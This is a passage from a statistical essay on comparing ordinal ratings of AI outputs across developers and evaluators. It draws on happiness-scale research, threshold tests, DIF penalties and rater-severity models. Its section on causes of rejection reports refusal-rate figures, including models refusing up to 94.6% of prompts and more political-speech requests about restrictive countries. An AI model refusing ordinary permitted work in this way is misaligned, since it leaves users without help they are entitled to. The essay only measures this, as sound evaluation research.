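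Equal spreads would not establish equal discrimination either. A group with s = 1 could have a = 2 and a quality variance of 0.75, or a = 1 and a quality variance of 0. In the second case, all its outputs are equally good and the ratings differ only because of noise. An AI judge that ignored the outputs and drew ratings at random in the right proportions would produce the same percentage of each rating as a careful judge.

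Padgett defines an item's discrimination as 1/s_g, which makes discrimination possible to estimate but changes its meaning. The curve linking happiness to answers was flatter in India than elsewhere, so by this definition the question discriminates less well there. Padgett adds that people in India may simply vary more. If so, the question could work well there, and a researcher who dropped it would be removing evidence of a real difference.

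### Alignment with a single item

Alignment optimisation may look like a way out because it needs no anchor. With one item, however, its baseline model has the surplus parameter described above. An analyst can get around this by treating s_g as a single quantity and setting m_g = 0 and s_g = 1 in each group at the start. The baseline thresholds are then the cumulative percentages converted into positions on a standard bell curve. Call them z_gk. Alignment keeps one group as the reference and chooses m_g and s_g for the others so that the rescaled thresholds

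t_gk = m_g + s_g z_gk

come as close as possible to those of the reference group.

In the numerical example, the baseline thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 at the starting point and −2, −1, 0 and 1 after the change. Setting m = 0.5 and s = 1 makes the two sets match exactly. Alignment would therefore estimate that quality had risen by 0.5, with no DIF, even if the evaluators had lowered their thresholds and the outputs were no better.

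With three categories, a perfect match is guaranteed as long as no category is empty. In the 2016 version of *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang use an example in which 20%, 60% and 20% of group A choose the low, middle and high categories, against 19%, 53% and 28% of group B. The baseline thresholds are −0.84 and 0.84 for A, and −0.88 and 0.58 for B. To match them, m and s must satisfy

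m − 0.88s = −0.84

m + 0.58s = 0.84

which gives s = 1.15 and m = 0.17. Two equations with two unknowns can always be solved here, and s is always positive because the thresholds rise in the same order in both groups. Perfect alignment on a three-point scale is thus a result of arithmetic and provides no evidence of invariance.

A fourth category adds a third threshold, and the shift and stretch chosen to match the first two thresholds may not match the third. One rating per output can reveal a difference in thresholds only if no shift and stretch can account for it. Bond and Lang base a test of common reporting on such differences.

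Even with several items, alignment depends on most parameters being nearly invariant. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, suggest that results are trustworthy if no more than roughly 25% of the item parameters differ across groups. About 22% differed in their own application, which used 17 civic knowledge questions from two surveys of pupils in 14 countries. With a single item, there is no comparable basis for trusting the results.

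Padgett applies a penalty of the same mathematical form to a single item, but holds the thresholds equal across countries and penalises differences in location and in discrimination as redefined above. A country whose location stays more than about 0.25 from the average becomes a candidate for uniform DIF. Suppose most developers had a location of 0 and one had a location of 0.5. Ordinary alignment would credit that developer with better outputs, while Padgett's rule, with a light penalty, would flag its ratings as possible DIF. The percentages would be the same in both analyses, so the conclusion would depend on which differences the analyst chose to penalise.

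### Rankings when thresholds are equal

Bond and Lang argue that comparing groups' mean quality is unsafe even if the thresholds are the same in every group, because the quality scale has no natural units.

The model measures quality on a scale where each group's distribution is a bell curve, but the ratings do not require that scale. Suppose we replace every quality value q by exp(q) and every threshold by exp(threshold). Each output stays on the same side of each threshold, so it gets the same rating, and the outputs keep their order from worst to best. But the distances between them change, and an average depends on those distances.

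Let developer A's outputs have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and developer B's have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. For the moment, ignore noise, so that these figures describe quality itself. If quality is measured by exp(cq), where c is a positive number that sets how strongly the scale stretches at the top, a group's mean becomes

exp(cm + c²s²/2)

With c = 1, the means are 2.72 for A and 2.33 for B, so A is still ahead. With c = 2, they are 20.1 and 29.4, and B is ahead. In the 2018 appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang give the general formula for the value at which the groups are level. Here it is

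c = 2(m_A − m_B)/(s_B² − s_A²) = 2 × 0.5/(1.69 − 1) = 1.45

B overtakes A because B's quality varies more. Above q = 2.17, B has a larger share of outputs than A, and the exponential scale gives those outputs much more weight. The scale −exp(−cq) stretches the bottom instead of the top, so it would reverse the ranking if the group with the higher mean also had the larger spread.

Bond and Lang prove that such a scale exists whenever two groups have normal distributions with different standard deviations. The two cumulative curves must then cross, so neither group is ahead at every level of quality. The proof also covers the logistic and several other common distributions. Only exactly equal spreads would prevent a reversal, and estimates of them from large samples will almost never be equal.

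Stretching the scale can change published rankings a lot. Using a survey of 57 countries, Bond and Lang ranked Ghana fourth for mean happiness on the bell-curve scale, first on a scale stretched at the top with c = 2, and 55th on a scale stretched equally at the bottom. In the version of their paper published in 2019, they report that transformations they consider plausible reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research.

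Noise brings back the earlier problem with s_g. Bond and Lang note that if the noise has the same variance in both groups, it cancels out of s_B² − s_A², so the estimate of the reversing c is still correct. If the variances differ, the noise does not cancel. In the example, B's larger spread might come entirely from less consistent evaluators. The quality of A's and B's outputs would then vary equally, A's outputs would be ahead at every level, and no change of scale could reverse the ranking. With only one rating per output, we cannot tell whether the evaluators account for all of B's extra spread.

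### How strongly the scale must bend

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) reply in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that most of these reversals require people to use the rating scale in an implausible way. In the example, the thresholds are one unit apart. With c = 1.45, each interval between thresholds becomes about 4.3 times as long as the one below it, so the range of quality that earns a 4 would be about 18 times as wide as the range that earns a 2.

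Kaiser and Vendrik cite several experiments in which people used scales more evenly. In one, participants gave numbers to labels from "very bad" to "very good". On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.09, 0.20, 0.47, 0.67 and 0.87, so the steps did not grow steadily. A Dutch survey asked people to report their happiness both on a continuous slider and on a scale with ten options. Apart from the rarely used lowest options, each interval was between 0.4 and 1.8 times as long as the one before. Kaiser and Vendrik treat factors outside that range as implausible for scales with many options, which would exclude the 4.3 needed here.

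Bond and Lang instead judge plausibility by comparing happiness with income. With thresholds at 0 and 1, they accept values of c up to 2, because happiness would then be no more skewed than income. But c = 2 also implies steps that grow by a factor of about 7.4, so a transformation that looks moderate compared with the income distribution looks extreme as a description of how people use a scale. In the example with A and B, the product of c and the standard deviation is 1.45 for A and 1.88 for B. By Bond and Lang's benchmarks, American income corresponds to 1.29 and American wealth to 1.68, so B's outputs would have to be more unequal in quality than Americans are in wealth. Kaiser and Vendrik object to comparing happiness with income, because extra income adds less and less to happiness, which should make happiness less skewed than income.

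Kaiser and Vendrik also ask whether a reversal is possible just by giving the categories new scores. It is impossible if one group has a smaller share of ratings at or below every cut. In the example, using the same four thresholds as before, the cumulative percentages are:

| | At most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 | At most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Developer B | 12.4% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 87.6% |

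A is better at every cut, so its average is higher whatever scores we give the five categories, provided that higher ratings get higher scores. Bond and Lang's reversal comes from differences within the top category. An output gets a 5 if its quality is above 1.5, but the curves cross at q = 2.17, and only 4.8% of each developer's outputs are above that crossing. At c = 1.45, those outputs account for 59% of B's average. They all received a 5, so the ratings contain no direct evidence of how far above 1.5 they were, and we have to extrapolate their quality from the bell curve. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative, and that seems right for this example.

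Later work supports them in part. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked British and American participants to position the points of an 11-point life satisfaction scale on a line. They measured unevenness with an index that is 0 for equal steps and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. The 883 people who passed the checks averaged 0.174, whereas a five-point scale whose steps grow by a factor of 4.3 scores about 0.71. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found almost identical regression coefficients for continuous and discrete answers about life satisfaction, which suggests that differences within categories seldom matter much.

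But they also reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing and found that plausible departures from equal steps could reverse about 25% of the results, and that allowing any increasing set of scores could reverse about 60%. Bond and Lang's warning therefore applies to a substantial minority of findings, even on assumptions their critics accept. The warning is strongest for short scales. Kaiser and Vendrik concede that people may use three categories unevenly, and that one of Bond and Lang's reversals, concerning income and happiness in the United States, may be plausible for that reason. Raters may also use the categories unevenly in an evaluation that sorts outputs into harmless, borderline and harmful.

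The reply does not help with severity, because Kaiser and Vendrik assume throughout that everyone uses the scale in the same way. Even if the steps are perfectly equal, one population could place all its thresholds half a unit lower. In the experiments, people judged their own lives or simple verbal labels, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to AI judges rating text.

Someone who mainly wants to know which developer's typical output is better can avoid the dispute about scales by comparing medians, because, as Kaiser and Lepinteur note, a change of scale cannot reverse their ranking. With common thresholds and the bell curves above, A's median output is better than B's for every value of c. This still requires common thresholds, since a uniform shift moves the estimated median as much as the mean.

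Medians are less useful for harmlessness, where the worst outputs may matter most. Suppose A has a higher mean harmlessness than B (0.5 against 0) but also a larger standard deviation (1.3 against 1). With the same thresholds, A would get fewer 1s than B (6.2% against 6.7%) and many more 5s. Yet 0.36% of A's outputs would fall below −3, compared with 0.14% of B's. These last two percentages are extrapolated from the bell curve, so Kaiser and Vendrik's objection applies to them too. But all outputs below −3 would get a 1, so the ratings could not rule out the difference either.

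## Two tests that need only the one rating

With one rating per output, if an evaluator population shifts or stretches all its thresholds, the resulting percentages will look exactly as if the outputs had changed. But a change in only one threshold can usually be detected if the scale has at least four points. Bond and Lang used this fact to test whether groups of survey respondents use a scale in the same way. Padgett has since proposed a method for finding differential item functioning (DIF) in a single item. Both methods come from research on happiness. In their basic form, they need only the number of times each group received or gave each rating, so an outsider could apply them wherever those counts are public.

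### Comparing the spacing of thresholds

Bond and Lang assume that the latent trait follows a bell curve in every group. They then choose each group's units so that its first threshold lies at 0 and its second at 1. A threshold t_k becomes

(t_k − t_1)/(t_2 − t_1)

On a five-point scale, the third and fourth thresholds can still differ between groups. The table applies the formula to the thresholds used earlier and to three possible changes.

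| | Thresholds | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| All lower by 0.5 | −2, −1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| All twice as far from 0 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Only the top one lower, by 0.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 0, 1, 2, 2.5 |

The rescaling removes a uniform shift or stretch completely, but not the change to the top threshold.

In practice nobody knows the thresholds, but the percentages are enough to calculate the rescaled values. Each cumulative percentage converts to a position on a standard bell curve, as in alignment with a single item. These positions can replace the thresholds in the formula because the group's mean and standard deviation cancel out.

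Sampling error will make the rescaled thresholds differ a little even if the true ones are identical, so Bond and Lang use a likelihood-ratio test. They fit a model to each group separately, with its own mean, standard deviation and free thresholds, and compare these fits with a model that keeps the separate means and standard deviations but gives all groups the same thresholds.

The degrees of freedom come from counting parameters. Suppose there are K categories and G groups. A separate model for one group has a mean, a standard deviation and K − 3 free thresholds, since two of the K − 1 thresholds are fixed. That makes K − 1 parameters per group and G(K − 1) in all. The shared model has 2G means and standard deviations but only one set of K − 3 free thresholds. The difference is

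G(K − 1) − 2G − (K − 3) = (K − 3)(G − 1)

With two developers, the test has two degrees of freedom on a five-point scale and one on a four-point scale. It has none on a three-point scale, because the shared model then fits any percentages exactly as long as no category is empty. A two-point scale gives only one percentage per developer, which is not enough to estimate both a mean and a standard deviation.

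A four-point scale makes a test possible, but the test has a large gap. Suppose one population has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, while another has thresholds at −2, 0 and 2 because raters avoid the end categories when rating its outputs. After rescaling, both sets are 0, 1 and 2, so the test cannot detect the difference, and the second population's outputs will seem to vary half as much. On a five-point scale, avoiding the end categories might move thresholds of −2, −1, 0 and 1 to −3, −1, 0 and 2. The rescaled values would be 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a large enough sample would reveal the difference.

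The separate models have as many parameters as there are independent percentages, so they reproduce the data exactly. The test statistic therefore reduces to a comparison of two sets of counts:

2 Σ observed × ln(observed / predicted)

where the sum covers every category in every group, and the predictions come from the model with shared thresholds. Suppose evaluators lower the top threshold to 1.0 for group 2 only, and the groups are equally good. The best shared thresholds then give the following predictions:

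| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, observed | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% |
| Group 1, predicted | 5.8% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 19.4% | 8.6% |
| Group 2, observed | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| Group 2, predicted | 7.7% | 22.9% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The shared model can't fit every group closely, and its fit is worst for the 4s. If each group has 1,000 outputs with exactly the observed percentages, the statistic is about 40, which is above the 6.0 needed for significance at the 5% level with two degrees of freedom.

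### The results for happiness

Bond and Lang replicated nine findings from happiness research and rejected shared thresholds in all six that they could test. They could not test the other three because those rested on three-point scales. These three were the failure of American happiness to rise with income, the decline in American women's happiness, and the effect of an experiment that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods.

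| Groups compared | Points on scale | Statistic | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age groups of men within 12 European countries | 4 | 195 | 156 |
| Years within 14 European countries | 4 | 491 | 197 |
| 59 countries | 4 | 593 | 58 |
| Married and never-married people | 7 | 84 | 8 |
| Married people with and without children at home | 7 | 21 | 8 |
| The same people in years with and without a disability | 7 | 23 | 4 |

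The evidence is much stronger in some rows than in others. If the hypothesis is true, the statistic should on average equal its degrees of freedom. In the comparison of countries, it was about ten times its degrees of freedom. The comparison of age groups gave a p-value of about 0.02, which would be unremarkable on its own. The last three rows come from a British survey that questioned the same people year after year. Repeated answers from one person carry less information than the same number of answers from different people. An ordinary likelihood-ratio test does not account for this, so those p-values are probably too small. Ratings of AI outputs have the same problem when a few annotators supply most of them.

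For disability, Bond and Lang also report the estimated thresholds. They conclude that disabled people have lower standards for reporting life satisfaction, particularly for the two highest ratings. If so, some of the apparent adaptation to disability is a change in how people answer. The first two rows below give their estimates, and the third re-expresses the estimates for disabled people so that the top two thresholds match instead of the bottom two.

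| Threshold between | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 0 | 1 | 2.19 | 3.61 | 5.50 | 7.73 |
| Disabled | 0 | 1 | 2.23 | 3.44 | 4.93 | 6.74 |
| Disabled, matched at the top | −0.57 | 0.66 | 2.17 | 3.66 | 5.50 | 7.73 |

The second and third rows fit the answers equally well. In the third, disabled people have the same standards as everyone else for the highest ratings but are more reluctant to give the lowest ones. The estimated gap in average satisfaction also shrinks, from 0.96 to 0.73. The analyst's choice of which two thresholds to fix doesn't change the test statistic, but it does change which thresholds seem to have moved. A rejection is therefore evidence that the spacing between thresholds differs somewhere. Bond and Lang's more specific conclusion about high standards depends on assuming that both groups use the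 bottom of the scale in the same way.

The same caution applies to the countries, because the height of a country's threshold for "very happy" depends on the distance between its two lower thresholds, which Bond and Lang set to 1 in every country. Mexico came first for average happiness but only 53rd for the height of its "very happy" threshold. This suggests that Mexicans call themselves very happy unusually readily, if the distance between the lower thresholds really is the same everywhere.

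### What else can cause a rejection

The hypothesis under test is that the groups share the same thresholds and that there is a scale on which quality follows a bell curve in every group. Bond and Lang call this a joint hypothesis and accept that a researcher who rejects it may give up either part.

The second part is weaker than it may sound, but it is still a restriction. One group's quality can always be made to follow a bell curve by stretching the scale in the right places. Stretching the scale for all groups moves their thresholds too, so the test result does not change. The problem arises if a scale that gives developer A's outputs a bell curve gives developer B's outputs some other shape.

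Refusals could easily have this effect. Suppose A's outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and evaluators apply thresholds of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 to both developers. B's full answers are exactly as good as A's, but B's model refuses a fifth of requests, and every refusal gets a 1. The percentages are then:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 6.7% | 24.2% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 6.7% |
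| Developer B | 25.3% | 19.3% | 30.6% | 19.3% | 5.3% |

B's rescaled thresholds are about 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.3, compared with 0, 1, 2 and 3 for A. Evaluators seem to demand far more of B before they give it a 4 or a 5, although they actually treat the two developers identically. With 1,000 outputs from each developer, the test statistic would be about 20, a clear rejection.

A mixture of this kind is realistic. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), Llama 3.1 refused 52.5% of the prompts in one dataset and 75.8% in another, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues gave 19 models the same biological research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Those prompts included work on toxins and dangerous pathogens, so ordinary requests would produce a narrower range.

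Evaluators tend to dislike refusals. Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' responses. Refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary responses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, gives the win rates as 8% for these refusals and 36% for ordinary responses.

Not all refusals would earn a 1, though. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate responses on seven-point scales, including one for helpfulness. Flat refusals did worst. Compared with a full answer, general information without usable details lowered people's opinions less than half as much as a flat refusal did. A developer whose model usually gives such general information would have a less distinct cluster of poor ratings, so the test would be less likely to reject.

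The prompts matter as well as the model. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by requesting flyers and poems that criticised governments. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive laws. Two batches of outputs from a single model could therefore fail a test of shared thresholds just because the prompts came from different sources.

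Leaving refusals out would solve the statistical problem in the example, since B's remaining ratings would match A's exactly. *Refusal Is Not Scored* describes this as standard preprocessing in bias evaluations. But the comparison would then ignore the fifth of requests that B's model refused. It could also change the mix of prompts. In one of that study's datasets, Llama refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans but only 20 of 60 about Americans, so most of the remaining answers were about Americans. It seems better to report the refusal rate separately and to test the ratings of full answers on prompts that both models answered.

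Comparing evaluator populations on the same outputs has the same problem. Suppose both populations rate B's outputs, and the second lowers all its thresholds by 0.5 but still gives every refusal a 1. Its rescaled thresholds are about 0, 1, 3.1 and 5.8, compared with 0, 1, 2.5 and 4.3 for the first. The test would have missed this uniform change if quality had followed a bell curve, but because quality is a mixture, the change looks like a difference in spacing.

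The populations may also disagree about the refusals themselves. Zheng and colleagues found that several reward models gave their highest scores to flat refusals when the user's stated purpose was malicious, although people rated such refusals poorly. A rejection would then reflect a real difference between people and AI judges, but in what they count as a good response, not in how good a response must be to get a 4.

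Another possible cause is that people within a population use the scale differently. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) cites a model by Christopher Barrington-Leigh in which some people use the whole scale while others use only a few "focal" values. If a third of a company's annotators used only 1, 3 and 5, the company's percentages would combine two ways of rating. The test might well reject, and the rejection would be correct, since this population does use the scale differently from one whose members all use every point. But the estimated thresholds would not describe either kind of annotator.

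### What a pass can show

Passing the test is no evidence that two populations are equally severe. If the second population lowers every threshold by 0.5 and quality follows a bell curve, the shared model still fits perfectly by setting the second group's mean quality 0.5 higher. The chance of rejection is then the same as if the thresholds were equal, however many outputs there are.

Differences of this undetectable kind may be common. Kaplan and Zhao (2025), in *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data*, describe a study by Maarten Lindeboom and Eddy van Doorslaer, who compared people's ratings of their own health with a more objective index. Lindeboom and van Doorslaer found few differences in reporting between groups defined by language, income or education, and nearly all of those were "index shifts", in which every threshold moves by the same amount. Without the objective index,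 these shifts would have looked like differences in health. Some comparisons by age and sex did show thresholds moving by different amounts. Kaplan and Zhao add that the study's tests assumed a normal distribution and would tend to find too many reporting differences if that assumption was wrong.

Bond and Lang recommend scales with several categories and routine tests of shared thresholds. If a ranking passes a test with reasonable power and holds under reasonable changes in the assumed distribution, they think it should have a good chance of broad acceptance. That is too generous if the populations might differ in severity. The annotators and AI judges in the invented example at the start had equally spaced thresholds half a unit apart. If annotators rated one developer's outputs and judges rated another's, the comparison would pass the test however many outputs were rated, and could still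 put the developers in the wrong order.

Even for differences that the test can detect, a pass means little if the sample is small. When only the top threshold moves, from 1.5 to 1.0, the test needs about 240 outputs per group for an 80% chance of rejecting at the 5% level. If the threshold moves only to 1.4, it needs about 9,000. With 100,000 ratings per developer, the test would almost certainly reject because of this smaller change, which adds only 0.014 to the mean rating and hardly affects the comparison. Yet it would miss a uniform shift of 0.5, which would add 0.48 to the mean. The estimated thresholds therefore matter at least as much as the p-value.

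These figures assume that every category contains a reasonable number of outputs. If only five of 1,000 outputs are rated 1, the position of the first threshold depends on those five. Setting that threshold to 0 spreads its uncertainty to all the others, so it is better to fix two thresholds near the middle of the scale.

An empty category is a more serious problem. None of the 1,300 Malaysians in the 59-country comparison described themselves as "not at all happy", so Bond and Lang could not compute a comparable threshold for Malaysia. The usual remedy is to merge the empty category with its neighbour in every group. Each merger removes a threshold, so a second merger on a five-point scale makes the test impossible.

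Splitting the data makes empty categories more likely. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) used a seven-point scale and had ten socioeconomic groups with fewer than 500 people, the smallest with 117. Further splits by age and employment would have left too few people in some groups to estimate the 17 parameters of its model. Bond and Lang's test needs only four parameters per group on a five-point scale, but an evaluation that divides outputs by developer, topic and language could soon have too few outputs in some groups as well.

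### Penalising differences between groups

Padgett presents the second method, in a working paper of January 2026, as the first way to assess DIF in a single item, although Bond and Lang had published their test in 2019. It starts from a heteroskedastic ordered probit model. "Ordered probit" means that a bell curve and a set of thresholds produce the ratings, and "heteroskedastic" means that the standard deviation may differ between groups. The thresholds t_k are the same for all groups. Padgett describes each group by its location m_g and its discrimination d_g, defined as 1/s_g. The probability of a rating of k is then

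P_gk = Φ(d_g(t_k − m_g)) − Φ(d_g(t_{k−1} − m_g))

This is the shared model in Bond and Lang's test. They treat any differences in m_g and s_g as differences in the latent trait and look for DIF in what the model fails to fit. Padgett looks for DIF in m_g and d_g themselves and assumes no differences in the spacing of thresholds.

The estimates maximise the log-likelihood minus a penalty for differences between groups:

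Σ w_g n_gk ln P_gk − (1/ν) Σ [f(m_g − m_h) + f(d_g − d_h)]

The first sum covers all groups and categories. Here n_gk is the number of ratings of k in group g, and w_g is a weight for the group. The second sum covers all pairs of groups. (Padgett's formula adds the penalty, which must be a slip if f is positive, since that would reward differences.) The number ν controls the strength of the penalty. A small ν pulls the groups towards a common location and discrimination, while a large one lets them differ. Padgett considers three forms of f:

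| Penalty | f(x) |
|---|---|
| Ridge | x² |
| Lasso | √(x² + ε) |
| Alignment | √(\|x\| + ε) |

As in alignment optimisation, ε is a small number that keeps the function well behaved at zero.

The choice of penalty affects which groups stand out. Suppose three developers have a location of 0 and a fourth has 0.6. Counting each pair once and ignoring ε, the ridge penalty is 1.08, the lasso penalty 1.80 and the alignment penalty 2.32. If the four locations are instead 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the penalties are 0.80, 2.00 and 3.38. The ridge penalty is therefore larger for a single outlier than for an even spread, while the alignment penalty is much smaller for the outlier. Padgett uses the alignment penalty, which favours solutions where a few groups are outliers and the rest are nearly equal, and says the effect of this choice needs more study.

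Padgett then treats a group as a candidate for uniform DIF if its location is more than about 0.25 from the average. A shift of 0.25 would raise a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold to 60%. A group is a candidate for DIF in discrimination if d_g, which averages 1, is below 0.90 or above 1.10. Padgett also recommends checking confidence intervals, so that random variation in a small group is not mistaken for DIF.

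The result depends on ν, and there is no agreed way to choose ν. Padgett cites advice from Asparouhov and Muthén that the penalty should contribute no more than 5–10% of the likelihood, but finds the reason for those figures unclear. Padgett suggests trying many values of ν and looking for a point where the penalty's share changes abruptly.

Padgett applied the method to the question about happiness. Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Turkey had locations outside the 0.25 limits over a wide range of penalties. Kenya and Egypt were outside them only when the penalty was light, so four to six countries had possible uniform DIF, depending on ν.

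Padgett uses these estimates to draw curves linking latent happiness to expected answers, and finds that Indonesians give higher answers than equally happy people elsewhere. India's curve is flatter, so very happy people there would give slightly lower answers than equally happy people elsewhere, and unhappy people slightly higher ones.

### From location to DIF

The meaning of m_g changes between the model estimation and these curves. When Padgett estimates the model, m_g is the average position of a group's members on the latent scale. For the curves, Padgett adds m_g to each individual's happiness, so equally happy people in different countries have different expected answers.

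For example, suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, all developers have a discrimination of 1, and most have a location of 0 but one has a location of 0.5. Padgett's curve would give an output of quality 0 an expected rating of 3.48 if it came from the unusual developer and 3.00 if it came from another. That difference is correct if evaluators favour this developer by 0.5. But if the developer's outputs are instead better by 0.5 on average, their quality already includes the extra 0.5. Two outputs of equal quality would then have the same expected rating whoever produced them, so there would be no DIF.

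Padgett concedes that Indonesians "may be happier OR may have a tendency to respond higher". So the method finds groups whose ratings have an unusual location or spread, but the ratings do not support calling the difference DIF.

A difference in the spacing of thresholds can also produce a misleading result. Suppose evaluators lower only the top threshold, from 1.5 to 1.0, for one developer among many, and the developers are otherwise alike. Padgett's model cannot represent this change. With a light penalty, it would give that developer a location of about 0.1, well inside the limits, and a discrimination of about 0.84, outside them. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the question discriminates poorly for this developer, or that the developer's outputs vary more in quality. It therefore makes sense to run Bond and Lang's test first, and to interpret m_g and d_g only if the shared thresholds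 fit reasonably well.

Kaplan and Zhao offer a check for differences in spread that does not assume a bell curve. It allows one group's thresholds to be higher than another's, as long as every threshold is higher by the same amount. The check applies if one group has smaller cumulative percentages at the bottom of the scale but larger ones at the top. The percentages below come from two groups with the same mean, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with 1.3.

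| | At most 1 | At most 2 | At most 3 | At most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6.7% | 30.9% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Second group | 12.4% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 87.6% |

In the first group, the 10th and 90th percentiles of evaluators' impressions both lie between the lowest and highest thresholds. In the second group, the 10th percentile lies below the lowest threshold and the 90th lies above the highest. The distance between the two percentiles must therefore be greater in the second group, whatever the shape of the distributions. The difference could arise because the second group's outputs vary more in quality or because its evaluators are less consistent. The inference fails if the thresholds are more widely spaced in one group than in the other.

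### Use as a screen

Padgett advises against the method when several items are available, and says it should not replace the usual tests. With a single item, it can still help an evaluator decide which groups of outputs to examine first. Suppose an evaluation covers 30 developers and three have unusual locations or discriminations. The evaluator could read a sample of those three developers' outputs, check how many are refusals, compare their length and formatting with those of the other developers' outputs, and collect more ratings for those three first.

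The evaluator should not correct or remove a developer's ratings just because the method flagged that developer. The developers with the best and worst outputs are the most likely to have unusual locations, so removing them would discard the differences the evaluation was meant to find.

An ordinary location does not rule out evaluator bias either. If a developer's outputs are worse than average by 0.5 and evaluators favour it by 0.5, its location is 0 and its ratings look normal.

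## Several evaluators rating the same output

With one rating per output, a shift in severity looks the same as a change in quality. A second evaluator who rates the same output removes much of this ambiguity. Both evaluators are rating the same quality, so a consistent difference between their ratings must come from the evaluators. Each evaluator's answer to a single item is then a separate indicator of the same latent quality, so one item can partly replace the several that are usually needed.

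### A term for the evaluator

The model that Sachdeva and Boudol use, with its separate term for each rater, is called the many-facet Rasch model. John Michael Linacre set it out in 1989. For a single item it reduces to

ln[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = q − c − t_k

where q is the quality of the output, c is the evaluator's severity, and t_k is the threshold between a rating of k − 1 and one of k. The unit of the left side is the logit. An extra 0.5 logits of severity divides the odds of the higher rating by about 1.65. The thresholds differ slightly from those of the graded response model: t_k marks the quality at which an evaluator with c = 0 is equally likely to give k − 1 and k.

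Suppose the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and an output has q = 0.5. An evaluator with c = 0 gives it 3.46 on average, and one with c = 0.5 gives it 3.00.

To see how two ratings separate severity from quality, take the outputs that received a 3 from one evaluator and a 4 from the other. Evaluator 1's odds of giving a 4 over a 3 are exp(q − c_1 − t_4), and evaluator 2's are exp(q − c_2 − t_4). If the two rate independently, dividing one by the other gives

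P(1 gives a 4 and 2 gives a 3) / P(1 gives a 3 and 2 gives a 4) = exp(c_2 − c_1)

Quality and the threshold both cancel. Suppose evaluator 1 gave the higher rating to 120 of these outputs and evaluator 2 to 73. The ratio is then 1.64, so evaluator 2 is more severe by about 0.5 logits, with a standard error of 0.15.

This estimate does not depend on how quality is distributed. In Bond and Lang's test, a cluster of refusals can look like a difference in thresholds, but a refusal that both evaluators rate 1 has no effect on this ratio.

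### Raters as items

*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys et al., 2026) fitted a model of this kind to ratings on a single question. Six language models answered 67 veterinary queries, and a sample of passages from the answers was split into 4,068 claims. Practitioners, students and recent graduates rated how much harm each claim could do if it was wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). Three people rated each claim, including at least one practitioner. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.467, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

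The team treated the annotators as if they were questions in an exam, so each annotator r has four thresholds of their own:

ln[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = q − t_rk

Here q is the claim's latent potential for harm. Psychometricians call this the partial credit model and use it for exam questions that each have their own scoring steps. Kartáč and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to the many-facet Rasch model with one item and separate thresholds for each annotator. The average of an annotator's thresholds is their severity, and the spacing between the thresholds shows how they use the scale.

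Evaluators differ only in severity if each evaluator r's thresholds are a common set shifted by a constant, so that t_rk = c_r + t_k. With three evaluators and a five-point scale, the unrestricted model has 12 thresholds and the restricted model has six free parameters, so a likelihood-ratio test with six degrees of freedom can check whether severity is the only difference.

In the veterinary data, the annotators' thresholds differed substantially, but they were in ascending order for all but one annotator. When thresholds are out of order, some category is not the most likely rating at any level of quality, so the annotator may not treat it as a distinct step. High agreement does not rule out disordered thresholds. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine AI raters agreed well about whether comments endorsed violence (alpha 0.758), although the thresholds for that question were badly out of order.

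Kartáč and colleagues gave each claim a single score by averaging the thresholds over all annotators and calculating the rating that an annotator with those average thresholds would be expected to give. This corrects for some claims happening to get three strict or three lenient annotators. It also makes the average strictness of all the annotators the standard.

They conclude that the annotators disagreed because they used the scale differently, not because they scored inconsistently. Part of that is well supported. The annotators' order of severity had a reliability of 0.99, and no annotator's ratings departed from the model much more than chance would predict. But the claims' estimated harm, based on three ratings each, had a reliability of 0.76. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to the number of ratings, implies that a single rating would have a reliability of about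 0.51 even after the model has adjusted for severity and thresholds, only slightly above the original alpha of 0.467. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement was about particular claims, and adjusting for severity cannot remove that.

### Linking the evaluators

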